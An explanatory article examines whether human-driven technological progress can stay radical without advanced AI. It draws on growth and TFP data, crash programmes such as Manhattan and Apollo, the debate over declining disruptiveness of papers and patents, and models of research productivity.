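# Whether human-driven technological progress can remain radical without advanced AI

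## What counts as radical progress, and what counts as doing without advanced AI?

Technological progress is the growth of what people know how to make and do. Nearly all of it so far has come from people such as scientists, engineers, farmers and mechanics, who found new methods that others copied and improved. Since industrialisation, it has been fast enough to remake daily life within a few generations. Many forecasters expect it to be far faster this century, but they usually assume that advanced AI will take over the research. Advanced AI here means artificial intelligence that can do most research work as well as human experts without their direction. If nobody builds such systems, or if governments forbid them, the pace of progress depends on people and whatever less capable tools they have.

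Writers disagree sharply about what people could achieve without advanced AI. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) judged stagnation "highly plausible" because slower population growth will probably mean slower growth in the number of researchers. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. He replies to those who would ban it that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", meaning that people will die of age and illness, as they always have. In his simplest model, the average person has 40 more years to live without superintelligence, and about 1,400 with it if medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old.

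In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023) proposes closing the "gates" to smarter-than-human autonomous AI and building powerful tools for people instead. In his chapter on that alternative, *Engineering the future*, he writes that by forgoing superintelligence "we may lose surprisingly little". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, count themselves among the technophiles in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* They object to rushing towards superintelligence because they think it would ruin the future that technophiles hope for.

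Only part of this dispute is about facts, such as how many researchers there will be. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) traced much of a related dispute, over whether human-level AI would transform society, to differing views about the right time frame and the long-run course of technology. Disagreement about progress without AI is often similar. People who predict stagnation and people who predict transformation may be measuring different things over different periods.

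### Three yardsticks

Economic growth is the easiest measure of radical progress to state. Davidson defines explosive growth as a rise of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the total output of all countries. When he wrote, gross world product was growing at about 3% a year, a tenth of that threshold. Income per head in the most advanced countries has grown at close to 2% a year for some 150 years. One objection to expecting explosive growth, which Davidson himself lists, is that it would be far faster than any growth yet observed.

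Radical progress can also be defined by compression, meaning how many years of normal progress fit into one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, uses "a century in a decade" as its benchmark and imagines the years from 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten. On that schedule, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific comes in late 1925 and the first Moon landing in mid-1929. About 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. The example is meant to show that people and institutions would have a tenth of the time to decide what to do about each invention, because they do not speed up along with the technology.

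Achieving a century of progress in a decade is also a very high bar for people without advanced AI. By the paper's estimate, total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over the decade, nearly doubling every year. Human research effort grows about 4% a year, which multiplies it by only about 1.5 in a decade.

Others judge progress by what people become able to do, regardless of when. Roots of Progress' *The Unlimited Horizon, part 2*, an essay in defence of ambitious technology, sketches a future in which people have cured ageing, travelled beyond Earth orbit for adventure as well as science, made energy so abundant that fresh water and raw materials are no longer scarce, and learned to build objects atom by atom. An advance doesn't have to look dramatic when it arrives. The essay notes that refrigerators, washing machines and vacuum cleaners were individually just conveniences,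 but together they transformed domestic life and helped to change the position of women.

The investor Peter Thiel holds that Western technology has stagnated for 50 years. *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel’s Myth of Stagnation* (2025) argues that his view of what counts as progress is too narrow, since small advances and new combinations of old ones often accumulate into large shifts. This is a fair reply, but it does not settle whether advances now accumulate faster or slower than they used to. Answering that question requires growth data.

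The same future can count as radical by one measure and not by another. Suppose that income per head grows 2% a year in a normal century, and that income keeps step with technology. Fitting a century of progress into a decade would then require growth of about 22% a year, and adding population growth of about 1% would still leave the world economy below Davidson's threshold. A century's worth of progress in a decade might also leave out the capabilities people most want. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* allows that this progress could come from mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation, even with no progress at all in medicine. Such a decade would be extraordinary, but people would still age during it. Output could also surge with few new inventions. If robots could build factories that build more robots, production might multiply for years using existing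 designs.

In the reverse case, human-driven progress looks much better. A civilisation that cured ageing in the year 2200, after two centuries of unremarkable growth, would fail the growth and compression tests but fully pass the capability test. For Bostrom, that success would come too late, because he counts the interests of people alive now. He does consider cases in which lifespans lengthen without advanced AI, so his position is less absolute than his slogan. Still, he applies a capability test with a deadline of about 40 years, and that deadline accounts for much of his disagreement with the optimists.

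### What ordinary growth does over a century

An economy that grows at an annual rate g for t years becomes (1 + g)^t times as large, so over many years a small difference in the growth rate makes a large difference in the economy's size.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Multiple after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 years | 2.7 |
| 2% | 35 years | 7.2 |
| 3% | 23 years | 19 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | about 250 billion |

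The last figure is not a forecast, because no economy on Earth could keep growing at 30% a year for a century. Growth that fast could only be temporary. At 2% a year, the pace rich countries have known since the nineteenth century, a country with an income of $50,000 a head would reach about $360,000 after a hundred years. At 30%, the same rise would take seven and a half years. A person who is 30 today would live to see that income only at the faster rate.

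Ordinary growth is radical if it lasts long enough. Roots of Progress says that most people in 1800 lived in what a modern reader would call extreme poverty, but thought of their lives as normal. It adds that people in 2200 may see our lives as extreme poverty too, "if exponential growth continues".

That condition is crucial. If growth in income per head fell evenly from 2% to zero over the coming century, income would still reach about 2.7 times its present level, the same as under steady 1% growth. But it would then stop rising, whereas steady 2% growth would multiply income by more than 50 over two centuries. Pessimists are mostly concerned with this kind of slow decline, which people could live through for decades without being sure it was happening.

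### Measuring technology

Income per head is only an indirect measure of technology. In the growth models that Davidson surveys, long-run growth in income per head comes entirely from better technology, because extra machines add less and less when methods stay the same. Over shorter periods, income can also rise because people save more, study longer or work more hours. Economists therefore use total factor productivity (TFP), output per combined unit of labour and capital, to measure technology.

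Nobody observes TFP directly. Economists start from an equation such as

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, and A is TFP. They measure everything except A and attribute to it whatever growth remains. Take an economy in which output and capital both grow at 3% a year and labour at 1%, and let α be one third. Capital accounts for 1 point of the growth and labour for about 0.7. The remaining 1.3 points are TFP growth.

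Such a remainder reflects more than technology. It rises when workers move from badly run firms to good ones, and falls when factories stand half idle in a recession. Errors in measuring capital or hours worked also affect it. Yet it misses much that most people would call progress. National output excludes the hours a washing machine saves at home, because nobody was paid for them. A free internet service adds little to measured output, however much people value it. If a treatment for ageing kept people at work for an extra century, statisticians would record much of the gain as additional labour. Because TFP is calculated from output, a discovery raises it only once firms use it, sometimes decades later.

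For these reasons, TFP is a reasonable measure of radical progress when progress is defined by growth, but a poor one when it is defined by capabilities. Slow TFP growth is evidence that new methods are adding little to production, but weaker evidence that scientific discovery has stalled.

### Three worlds without superintelligence

Researchers already use AI, in places for work they could not have done by hand, so a world with no AI is no longer a realistic comparison, though the phrase "without advanced AI" can suggest one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that scientists have used to predict the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and estimates that experimental methods would in some ways have needed millions of researcher-years for the same result. This somewhat overstates AlphaFold's contribution, because a prediction is not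 a laboratory measurement. Still, anyone who asks what people can do "on their own" has to say which AI they keep, and there are at least three answers.

In a world with *no AI beyond today's*, developers stop making AI more capable, but everyone else goes on finding uses for what exists. That world would still change, and how much would depend on when the freeze began. A commenter on the forum post *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* guesses that if AI stopped at 2027 levels, economic growth would still rise comfortably above 5% a year. The commenter reasons that AI is already general enough to replace a fair amount of manual labour, and that the remaining obstacles are ordinary engineering: choosing which robots to mass-produce, training them for particular jobs, and making chips use less energy. Another participant finds this hard to believe. If the guess is right, a freeze could be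 far from stagnation, since growth of 5% would double the world economy every 14 years, though that is still far below the explosive range.

*Tool AI only.* Tool AI assists people with particular tasks and lacks general autonomy. In this world developers keep improving it, so a chemist in 2060 would have far better instruments than a chemist today but would still choose the problems and direct the work. Aguirre would forbid artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system without a high level of at least one of these can remain a tool. AlphaGo, for example, plays the board game Go better than any person but is narrow. His category of tools also includes general systems of human ability, so long as people keep meaningful control of them, and some of those would come close to advanced AI. He argues that physics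 and medicine have plenty of human talent, and that better tools would help those people achieve more. He grants that immortality and the cure for all diseases would take longer without AGI and calls this "a real cost", but he doesn't estimate the delay. By Bostrom's yardstick, the length of that delay is almost all that matters.

In a world with *human-level AI but no superintelligence*, AI systems can do a researcher's job unsupervised, but no single system greatly surpasses the best people. A treaty that banned only superintelligence would allow this world, and progress in it may still be radical because developers can copy software. There are roughly ten million working human researchers, and no comparable limit applies to the number of AI researchers. In the most cautious scenario in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, AI research effort matches human research effort just as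 training runs reach their maximum size, and AI does not start a self-sustaining cycle of improving its own software. Research effort still grows about fivefold a year, which in the paper's simple model is enough for more than 300 years of progress in a decade. The model leaves out slow experiments and scarce laboratory equipment. After allowing for them, the paper still rates a century of progress in a decade as more likely than not.

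Only the frozen world and the tool world do without advanced AI. Someone who claims humanity can give up superintelligence and keep radical progress might mean any of the three worlds, and the claim is much easier to defend if large numbers of artificial researchers remain available. Optimists do not always exclude advanced AI. Roots of Progress includes "AI workers" able to staff whole virtual businesses in its picture of the future, so that picture does not describe what people would do alone.

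Boxing and lock-in complicate the choice between building superintelligence and forbidding it. Boxing means confining an AI so that it affects the world only through narrow, supervised channels, in the hope of getting its discoveries without letting it act freely. Lock-in means that some values, institutions or limits become fixed for a very long time. A permanent limit on research would be one example.

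## How fast has human effort moved technology so far?

People have already made one radical transformation without advanced AI, if "radical" means changing the human condition as much as industrialisation did. There is less precedent for radical change in the sense of progress much faster than today's. In the fastest half-century on record, technology in the leading economy improved only about twice as fast as it does now.

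### Two per cent a year

The United States has been at or near the technological frontier since the late nineteenth century, so economists usually use its growth to judge what new technology can do. *How I Work and Other Random Points* (Jones 2023), a set of lecture slides by a Stanford growth economist, traces the 2% annual growth of American GDP per person back to about 1880. Since then, Americans have adopted electric power, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, jet travel and the computer. Each changed daily life, but none permanently raised the growth rate. They seem to have kept growth going at its old pace, which still multiplied income about twenty-fold in 150 years.

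TFP growth has been much less steady. The table combines earlier estimates from the economist Robert Gordon's *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) with later ones from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026).

| Period | US TFP growth per year | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1920–70 | 1.9% | Gordon |
| 1970–94 | 0.6% | Gordon |
| 1990–2000 | 0.9% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
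| 2000–07 | 1.3% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 2007–19 | 0.6% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 2019–25 | 1.0% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |

Gordon's figures cover the whole economy, while the Bureau's cover only private business outside farming, so small differences between the two mean little. The fall after 1970 is far too large to be explained by this difference in coverage, and it appears within Gordon's own figures.

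Growth in income per head slowed less than TFP growth because it also came from other sources. Jones divides the 2% annual growth since the 1950s into 0.5 points from better education, 0.2 from a larger share of the population in work, and 1.3 from TFP. (His TFP figure is higher than the official one because he credits technology with the extra machinery that firms install in response to it.) He attributes 0.3 of the 1.3 points to a better use of talent, which raises income without any new inventions. White men made up 94% of American doctors, lawyers and managers in 1960 and 60% in 2010. The future Supreme Court justice Sandra Day O'Connor graduated third in her class at Stanford Law School in 1952, and her only job offer from a private firm was as a legal secretary. On these estimates, new ideas account for only about half of the growth in American income per head since the 1950s.

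TFP grew 1.5% in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025, but single years are a poor guide. In the *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* series from FRED, the St. Louis Fed's database, it rose 3.9% in 2021 and fell 1.1% in 2022. In the San Francisco Fed's quarterly *Total Factor Productivity* series, TFP rose an estimated 1.1% over the year to the second quarter of 2026, but fell 0.42% after an adjustment for how intensively firms were using their workers and machines.

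Growth in output per hour looks better, at 2.5% a year since the start of 2023, compared with 1.5% from 2005 to 2022 and 3.3% from 1996 to 2004, according to the San Francisco Fed's *SF FedViews* (2026). But output per hour also rises when firms buy more equipment, and American firms have recently been buying a lot of it. In *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, Abdelrahman and Foerster (2026) found no strong evidence yet of a lasting acceleration. They did find that recent data resemble the mixed signals of the early 1990s, before the last surge, which economists recognised only when it was well under way.

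If the acceleration proves real, it will be hard to use as evidence about human-driven progress, because some of it may come from AI and nobody has separated that part from the rest.

### Can the great inventions happen again?

Gordon thinks the fast growth of the mid-twentieth century came from inventions that can happen only once. Between 1870 and 1970, American homes gained running water, sewers, electric light and central heating. Travel sped up from the pace of a horse to that of a jet airliner by 1958, and airliners today fly no faster. Computers, in his account, transformed communication and entertainment but had much less effect on food, clothing, housing and transport. He expects ageing populations, stalled gains in schooling, inequality and public debt to slow income growth further.

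Gordon's argument is good evidence that particular needs, once met, stop producing growth, but weaker evidence that no needs of similar size remain. For example, no invention has yet reduced the harm from ageing as much as sewers reduced typhoid. His claim is therefore partly a forecast about which inventions are coming. He predicted that output per hour would grow about 1.2% a year over the 25 years from 2015. Bureau of Labor Statistics data show it growing 2.2% a year from 2019 to 2025, though this figure covers only private business outside farming, where productivity usually grows faster than in the whole economy, and the period includes a pandemic. Even so, Gordon's forecast looks too low so far.

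Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, agrees about the slowdown but expects it to end. In *The Great Stagnation* (2011), he argued that the United States had used up its "low-hanging fruit" of free land, bright children who had never been to school, and the practical uses of nineteenth-century science. He thought the internet was a real advance, but that much of its value was free enjoyment, which creates few jobs and little revenue. He expected growth to stay on a plateau until new breakthroughs arrived, but he gave no date for them, so a slowdown of almost any length would fit his argument.

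Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, puts more weight on scientific instruments. Experiments with air pumps taught people about vacuums and atmospheric pressure, which early steam engines used. X-ray crystallography, a product of twentieth-century physics, gave biologists the structure of DNA. Each round of science yields tools for the next, and today's researchers have sequencing machines, lasers and computers that earlier generations lacked. Mokyr also thinks that output statistics miss much of the benefit of new technology.

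Mokyr's argument explains why discovery need not run out, but not how fast it will go. Instruments improved throughout the decades when TFP growth slowed. Mokyr's defenders can reasonably point to the delay between a new technology and its productivity gains. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but American factories got the main productivity gains from electric motors only in the 1920s.

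It would take years of economy-wide growth data to distinguish these three views. Ten or fifteen years of TFP growth near 2%, spread across many industries, would be strong evidence against Gordon's view and consistent with Cowen's and Mokyr's. Continued growth of 1% or less would favour Gordon, though Cowen could still argue that faster growth was yet to come. Mokyr's view implies more specifically that fields with powerful new instruments should advance faster than fields without them. One could test this by comparing outcomes, such as deaths from particular diseases, before and after a new tool arrived. Counting discoveries would be a poor test because researchers with better tools may simply publish more small ones.

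### Fast fields in a slow economy

Some technologies have improved so quickly that, if the whole economy had kept up with them, its growth would have been explosive.

| Measure | Start | End | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a leading processor | 2,300 (1971) | 80 billion (2022) | +41% |
| Cost of sequencing a human genome | $95 million (2001) | about $500 (2022) | −44% |
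| Price of solar modules per watt, in 2019 dollars | $106 (1976) | $0.38 (2019) | −12% |

The processors are Intel's 4004 and Nvidia's H100. The sequencing costs come from the US National Human Genome Research Institute and the solar prices from Our World in Data. Jones gives 35% a year for chip density, which is nearly the same as 41% if it compounds continuously. Chips also became larger, so transistors per square millimetre rose more slowly, by about 29% a year between the same two processors.

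Progress in these fields has sometimes sped up suddenly. DNA sequencing costs fell about a hundredfold in the two years after late 2007, when laboratories switched to machines that read millions of fragments at once.

Such gains barely raise economy-wide TFP growth, mainly because the industries are small. An industry contributes roughly its own productivity growth multiplied by its sales as a share of GDP. If an industry with sales of 0.5% of GDP improves by 40% a year, it adds 0.2 percentage points. World spending on DNA sequencing is about 0.01% of world output, so even a 44% yearly improvement adds less than 0.01 percentage points.

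Rapid productivity growth can also shrink an industry's share of the economy. Suppose half of all workers make chips and half cut hair, and customers always want the two in the same proportion. Productivity grows 30% a year in chips and 1% in haircuts. Total output grows by about 14% in the first year. But chip making needs fewer workers each year, so workers move to cutting hair. After ten years only 7% of workers still make chips, and growth is down to 2.7%. After twenty years it is 1.1%, barely above the rate for haircuts. Real customers are more flexible, and they have bought far more computing as it became cheaper. That is why the computer industry grew large enough to help lift American productivity in the late 1990s. But people can use only so many haircuts or genome sequences, however cheap they become.

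When one step becomes faster or cheaper, the steps around it can still limit overall progress. A clinic can now read a patient's genome for a few hundred dollars, but the trial of a drug that relies on that information still takes years. Cheaper solar modules do not reduce the cost of land, installers or the grid connection.

For the same reasons, a single fast field is a bad guide to technology as a whole. Fisher and Severini recount that early in the twentieth century, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated a general law of acceleration from the rate at which coal output doubled. He concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later generalized from computer chips. He accepts that each technology levels off, but believes that newer ones improve faster and keep overall progress accelerating. American growth has stayed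 near 2% for a century and a half, which gives that belief little support.

### What crash programmes achieved

Governments have sometimes obtained a technology much faster than usual by spending without much regard to cost. The US Army took over the atomic bomb project in the summer of 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or more than $30 billion in today's money. Most of that went to factories for making enriched uranium and plutonium, and about 4% went to Los Alamos, where physicists designed the weapons. Nobody knew which way of enriching uranium would work best, so the managers built plants for three methods at once.

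They could risk using unproven methods because the physics was already clear. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had found in December 1938 that uranium atoms split when struck by neutrons. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, worked out that a bomb would need a surprisingly small amount of uranium-235.

Apollo landed people on the Moon in July 1969, eight years after President Kennedy's speech of May 1961. The programme cost about $26 billion, or some $260 billion in 2020 prices, and employed around 400,000 people at its height. It needed superb engineering but hardly any new basic science. Newton had supplied the laws of motion, Robert Goddard had flown a liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926, and engineers were developing the Moon rocket's main engine before Kennedy spoke. The landings ended in 1972. The programme had reached its target and trips to the Moon were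 still expensive, so there was little reason to keep funding them.

COVID-19 vaccines were developed even faster. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and British regulators authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 2 December. The previous record, for mumps in the 1960s, was about four years. Moderna was able to settle on its vaccine's design within two days of seeing the genome only because of earlier work. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had reported how to alter messenger RNA so that it provokes less inflammation. Researchers studying a related virus, MERS, had learned how to hold its spike protein in the shape that a vaccine should imitate. Most of 2020 went on trials and manufacturing. Governments shortened those by paying for doses before the results were in, and companies overlapped stages that they normally run in sequence. Operation Warp Speed,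 the American programme, committed roughly $18 billion in 2020. So many people were catching the virus that the trials produced results within months.

All three programmes had a target that anyone could recognise, a buyer who cared more about time than money, and science that already pointed to a solution. Progress without that science has been much slower. In 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have an HIV vaccine ready for testing in about two years. After decades of research and billions of dollars, there is still no licensed vaccine. HIV mutates quickly and hides inside immune cells, and nobody knew in advance what kind of immune response a vaccine had to produce.

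The method does generalise, but to a limited class of problems, those where the science is ready and only the engineering remains. A rich country could afford several programmes on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo at once, since each took about 0.4% of American GDP in its peak years, but it would quickly run short of suitable problems. A government that kept looking for them could bring many useful technologies forward by years or decades. To keep up the pace for a century, it would also need new science to arrive faster.

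### Are papers and patents becoming less disruptive?

Whether science is still producing work of that kind is the subject of a long dispute about citations. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million American patents. Their measure, the CD index, starts from the idea that a disruptive paper makes its predecessors obsolete, so that later authors cite it without citing the work it built on. For a given paper, take everything published in the next five years that cites the paper or its references, and compute

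CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

where F is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only the references. If ten later works divide into six, one and three, the index is (6 − 1) / 10 = 0.5. It runs from −1, for work that purely consolidates what came before, to 1, for work that purely disrupts it. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62.

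The index is a crude guide to importance. David Baltimore's Nobel-winning 1970 paper on RNA viruses scores −0.55, although it helped to overturn the belief that genetic information flows only from DNA to RNA. Still, the average score in the physical sciences fell from 0.36 in 1945 to 0 in 2010, and in the social sciences from 0.52 to 0.04. The average for drug and medical patents fell from 0.38 in 1980 to 0.03 in 2010. The study that measured these declines questions whether researchers had simply made the easy discoveries first, since it would be odd for every field to run out of them at a similar rate.

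Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, traced the decline to missing data. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, and a single later citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. A fault in plotting software had hidden about 970,000 such top-scoring papers and 142,000 patents from the original charts of the distribution, though they still counted in the averages. When Holst and colleagues removed the top scorers, the decline in papers almost disappeared and the decline in patents shrank substantially. They then checked 100 papers and 100 patents for which the databases listed no references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have some. Because such gaps are more common in older records, improvements in record-keeping could make originality appear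 to decline.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the critics had relied on a poor database. About a fifth of the entries they could match to another source were editorials, obituaries, book reviews and other items that weren't research. The entries also included children's books. Of the critics' 100 sampled papers, 48 also appear in Web of Science, the database behind the original study of papers, and 45 of those have their references properly recorded there. More importantly, Park and colleagues ran the critics' statistical model, which allows for missing references, on the original data. The index still fell, by 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010 and by 0.155 for patents between 1980 and 2010. They point out that the drop for papers is about as large as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel winner's.

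Both sides are partly right. The adjusted fall of 0.082 is statistically solid, but it is much smaller than the unadjusted falls of 0.36 in the physical sciences and 0.48 in the social sciences. The comparison is rough because the model also adjusts for other changes in citation habits, but it suggests that most of the well-known decline for papers came from how people cite and record research. A smaller decline remains for papers, and perhaps half of the decline remains for patents.

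*Nature* published the critique and the reply together on 12 August 2026. The critique now has a milder title, in which data errors only "can partially drive" the measured decline, but neither side's public statements are much milder. Vrije Universiteit Brussel, where most of the critics work, quotes one of them saying that almost the entire decline disappears. INSEAD, the business school where Park now teaches, quotes a co-author of the original study saying that the finding "holds every time".

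Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that the index is also flawed because it drifts down as the literature grows. With more papers to cite and longer reference lists, later authors are more likely to cite something that a given paper also cited, which moves that paper's score towards zero regardless of how good its ideas were. According to The Economist, their reanalysis suggested that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015.

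On the other side, *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 105 studies, most of which report a decline. The original three authors helped to compile the list, and many of the studies apply similar measures to overlapping databases, so the findings are far from independent. The most useful studies don't rely on citations. One analysed the text of American patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others found that new firms were displacing old ones less often. The exceptions to the decline tend to be young or fast-moving fields, such as fetal surgery and AI research after 2014.

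The number of disruptive works matters more for the pace of progress than the average score across all works, because routine papers lower the average without undoing any breakthroughs. Park and colleagues themselves found that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents had stayed nearly constant for decades. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (Macher, Rutzer and Weder, 2023) found that the number of highly disruptive patents has risen since 1980, particularly in information technology. These counts can be distorted by some of the same data errors, since a missing reference list can make a routine paper look highly disruptive. If the counts are roughly right, the rate of breakthroughs has held steady or risen, but the research workforce producing them has grown many times over.

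## Why does each advance take more researchers than the last?

Research effort in the United States has grown more than twentyfold since the 1930s, yet technology improves no faster than it did then. The average researcher must therefore improve technology by a much smaller percentage than in the 1930s. Economists disagree about why, but most start from the idea production function, an equation that relates growth in technology to the amount of research.

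### An equation for new ideas

The simplest version comes from Paul Romer, who won a Nobel prize for explaining how ideas sustain growth. Any number of people can use the same idea at once. A second car factory needs its own workers and machines, but it can copy the first factory's designs for nothing. In Romer's model of 1990,

growth rate of A = α × S

where A is the level of technology (in practice, TFP), S is research effort and α is a constant. A fixed number of researchers then produces steady growth for ever, and doubling their number doubles the growth rate. Charles Jones, the Stanford economist, objected in 1995 that the number of American researchers had risen about fivefold since 1950 without any such acceleration. He and others proposed a more general form:

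growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 3/4, doubling the number of researchers raises their combined output by only 68%, because some of them work toward the same discoveries. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. If β is 2.4, a 10% improvement in technology cuts the growth rate that the same researchers can produce by about 20%.

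Growth stays steady only if the right-hand side of the equation stays constant. S^λ grows λ times as fast as S, while A^(−β) shrinks β times as fast as A grows. The two cancel out when λ × (growth of S) equals β × (growth of A), which gives

growth of A = λ × (growth of S) / β

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse set λ at 3/4 and β at 2.4, and assume research effort grows 4% a year. Technology then grows 0.75 × 4 / 2.4 = 1.25% a year, close to the 1.3 points that Jones attributes to TFP since the 1950s. The match is weak evidence for the model because economists estimate β from much the same growth data.

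In models of this kind, called semi-endogenous, growth comes from research but lasts only if research effort keeps growing. Suppose governments doubled the number of researchers overnight, and research effort then kept growing at 4% a year. With MacAskill and Moorhouse's values, technology growth would jump from 1.25% to 2.1% a year. But faster progress would also make ideas harder to find sooner, so about half of the extra growth would be gone after 16 years. Growth would eventually return to 1.25%, with technology 24% above the level it would otherwise have reached, or about 17 years ahead.

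### Eighteen times the researchers

The best-known evidence that β is above zero comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They calculated research productivity (growth divided by research effort) for several industries and the whole American economy. If Romer's simple equation were right, research productivity would stay constant.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort by dividing spending on research and development (R&D) by the average pay of highly educated workers, which gives the number of such workers the money could have hired. This method also counts equipment spending as the number of workers it could have hired, and gives less weight to less able researchers because they earn less.

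"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" treats the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip every two years as a constant rate of progress. The research effort behind it rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. That is about 7% a year, so the industry had to double its research roughly every ten years to keep improving chips at the same pace. Counting only the spending most relevant to chip density reduces the increase to eightfold, and a broader count raises it to 26-fold.

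The table shows some of the results in the 2017 draft by Bloom and colleagues.

| Field | Period | Growth in research effort | Research productivity halves every | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 10 years | 0.2 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 7 years | 7.2 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 11 years | 6.8 |
| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2015 | 9-fold | 20 years | – |
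| Deaths from heart disease | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 10 years | – |
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | 23-fold | 13 years | 3.4 |

The crop figures count only research on better seeds. Including research on pesticides and other crop protection makes the declines smaller, and for cotton produces a slight rise instead. For heart disease, research effort is measured by the number of published clinical trials. Cancer research also became less productive by that measure. Each published trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but with just over one by 2006. Cancer research had become more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, however, so ideas in a field may get easier to find before they get harder to find.

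Research productivity has fallen across the American economy as a whole, even though new fields can take over from old ones, as electricity can from steam and gene editing from older methods of breeding. Economy-wide figures, which include growth from both new and old fields, put the fall at a factor of 41 from the 1930s to the 2000s. Rising effort accounts for a factor of 23, and slower TFP growth for the rest. To keep growth constant, the country would have to double its research effort every 13 years. If λ is 3/4 instead of 1, research productivity halves only every 17 years, but effort still has to double about every 13, because each extra researcher adds less. OECD estimates put the halving time for research productivity at 13 years in Germany and only three in China, though China's rapid expansion of R&D probably explains much of its figure.

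β measures how much harder a 1% improvement makes the next one. It is only about 0.2% for chips, compared with 3.4% for the economy as a whole, which explains why firms spend heavily on chip research even though its productivity has fallen so fast. That productivity fell quickly because chips improved so quickly, at 35% a year. Demand for computing made the extra research worth paying for.

These results all measure progress as percentage growth. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the paper, questions that choice, and Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Measuring absolute gains instead reverses the result for chips. Density rose more than a million-fold, so a researcher in 2014 added far more transistors than one in 1971. The choice matters much less for the economy as a whole, because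 American TFP only roughly tripled between the 1930s and the 2000s, and even the absolute gain per researcher fell more than tenfold.

### Why ideas might get harder to find

One explanation is that people make the easy discoveries first. But even if equally capable researchers searched at random, advances would become rarer, because each one raises the standard for the next. Suppose that each new design is a random draw and counts as an advance only if it beats all earlier ones. The tenth design then has a one in ten chance of being an advance, and the hundredth has a one in a hundred chance. Drug companies face this problem with high cholesterol, because a new treatment has to improve on cheap pills that already work well.

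The other common explanation is the burden of knowledge. Researchers have to learn what others have found before adding to it, and there is more to learn every year. Benjamin Jones, an economist whose 2009 work Bloom and colleagues cite, found that inventors were getting their first patents at a later age and working in larger teams. The later start cannot account for much by itself. If training took five more years out of a 40-year career, a researcher would lose an eighth of their working life, which is tiny beside a 41-fold fall in productivity. Specialisation could matter more. If each person masters a narrower field, a project needs more people, they must spend time explaining things to one another, and nobody may know enough to notice that a method from one field would solve a problem in another.

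Better teaching, longer careers or better ways of searching the literature could lighten the burden of knowledge, but none of them would bring back the easy discoveries, so it matters which explanation is right. The burden of knowledge better fits the similar slowdown across fields, because all fields accumulate knowledge. Park and colleagues thought it odd that every field should run out of easy discoveries at a similar rate.

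Bloom and colleagues did not test these explanations against each other. They also mention two more explanations. Established firms may be doing more research to defend their markets than to improve their products, and governments may be funding too little basic science. Either would lower measured research productivity even if there were as many discoveries left to make as before.

### More patents, less growth

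Research productivity here is growth divided by effort, so it also falls if researchers find good ideas that nobody uses. An essay in the magazine Asterisk gives the example of plant breeders who develop a better seed that farmers do not buy. Crop yields would not rise, so the breeders would look unproductive even though their research had succeeded.

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026, first released in 2025), Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues tried to separate finding ideas from using them. They matched patents to US Census Bureau records of private employers outside farming, starting in 1977, to study how many patents firms obtained for their research and how much firms grew when they obtained more patents.

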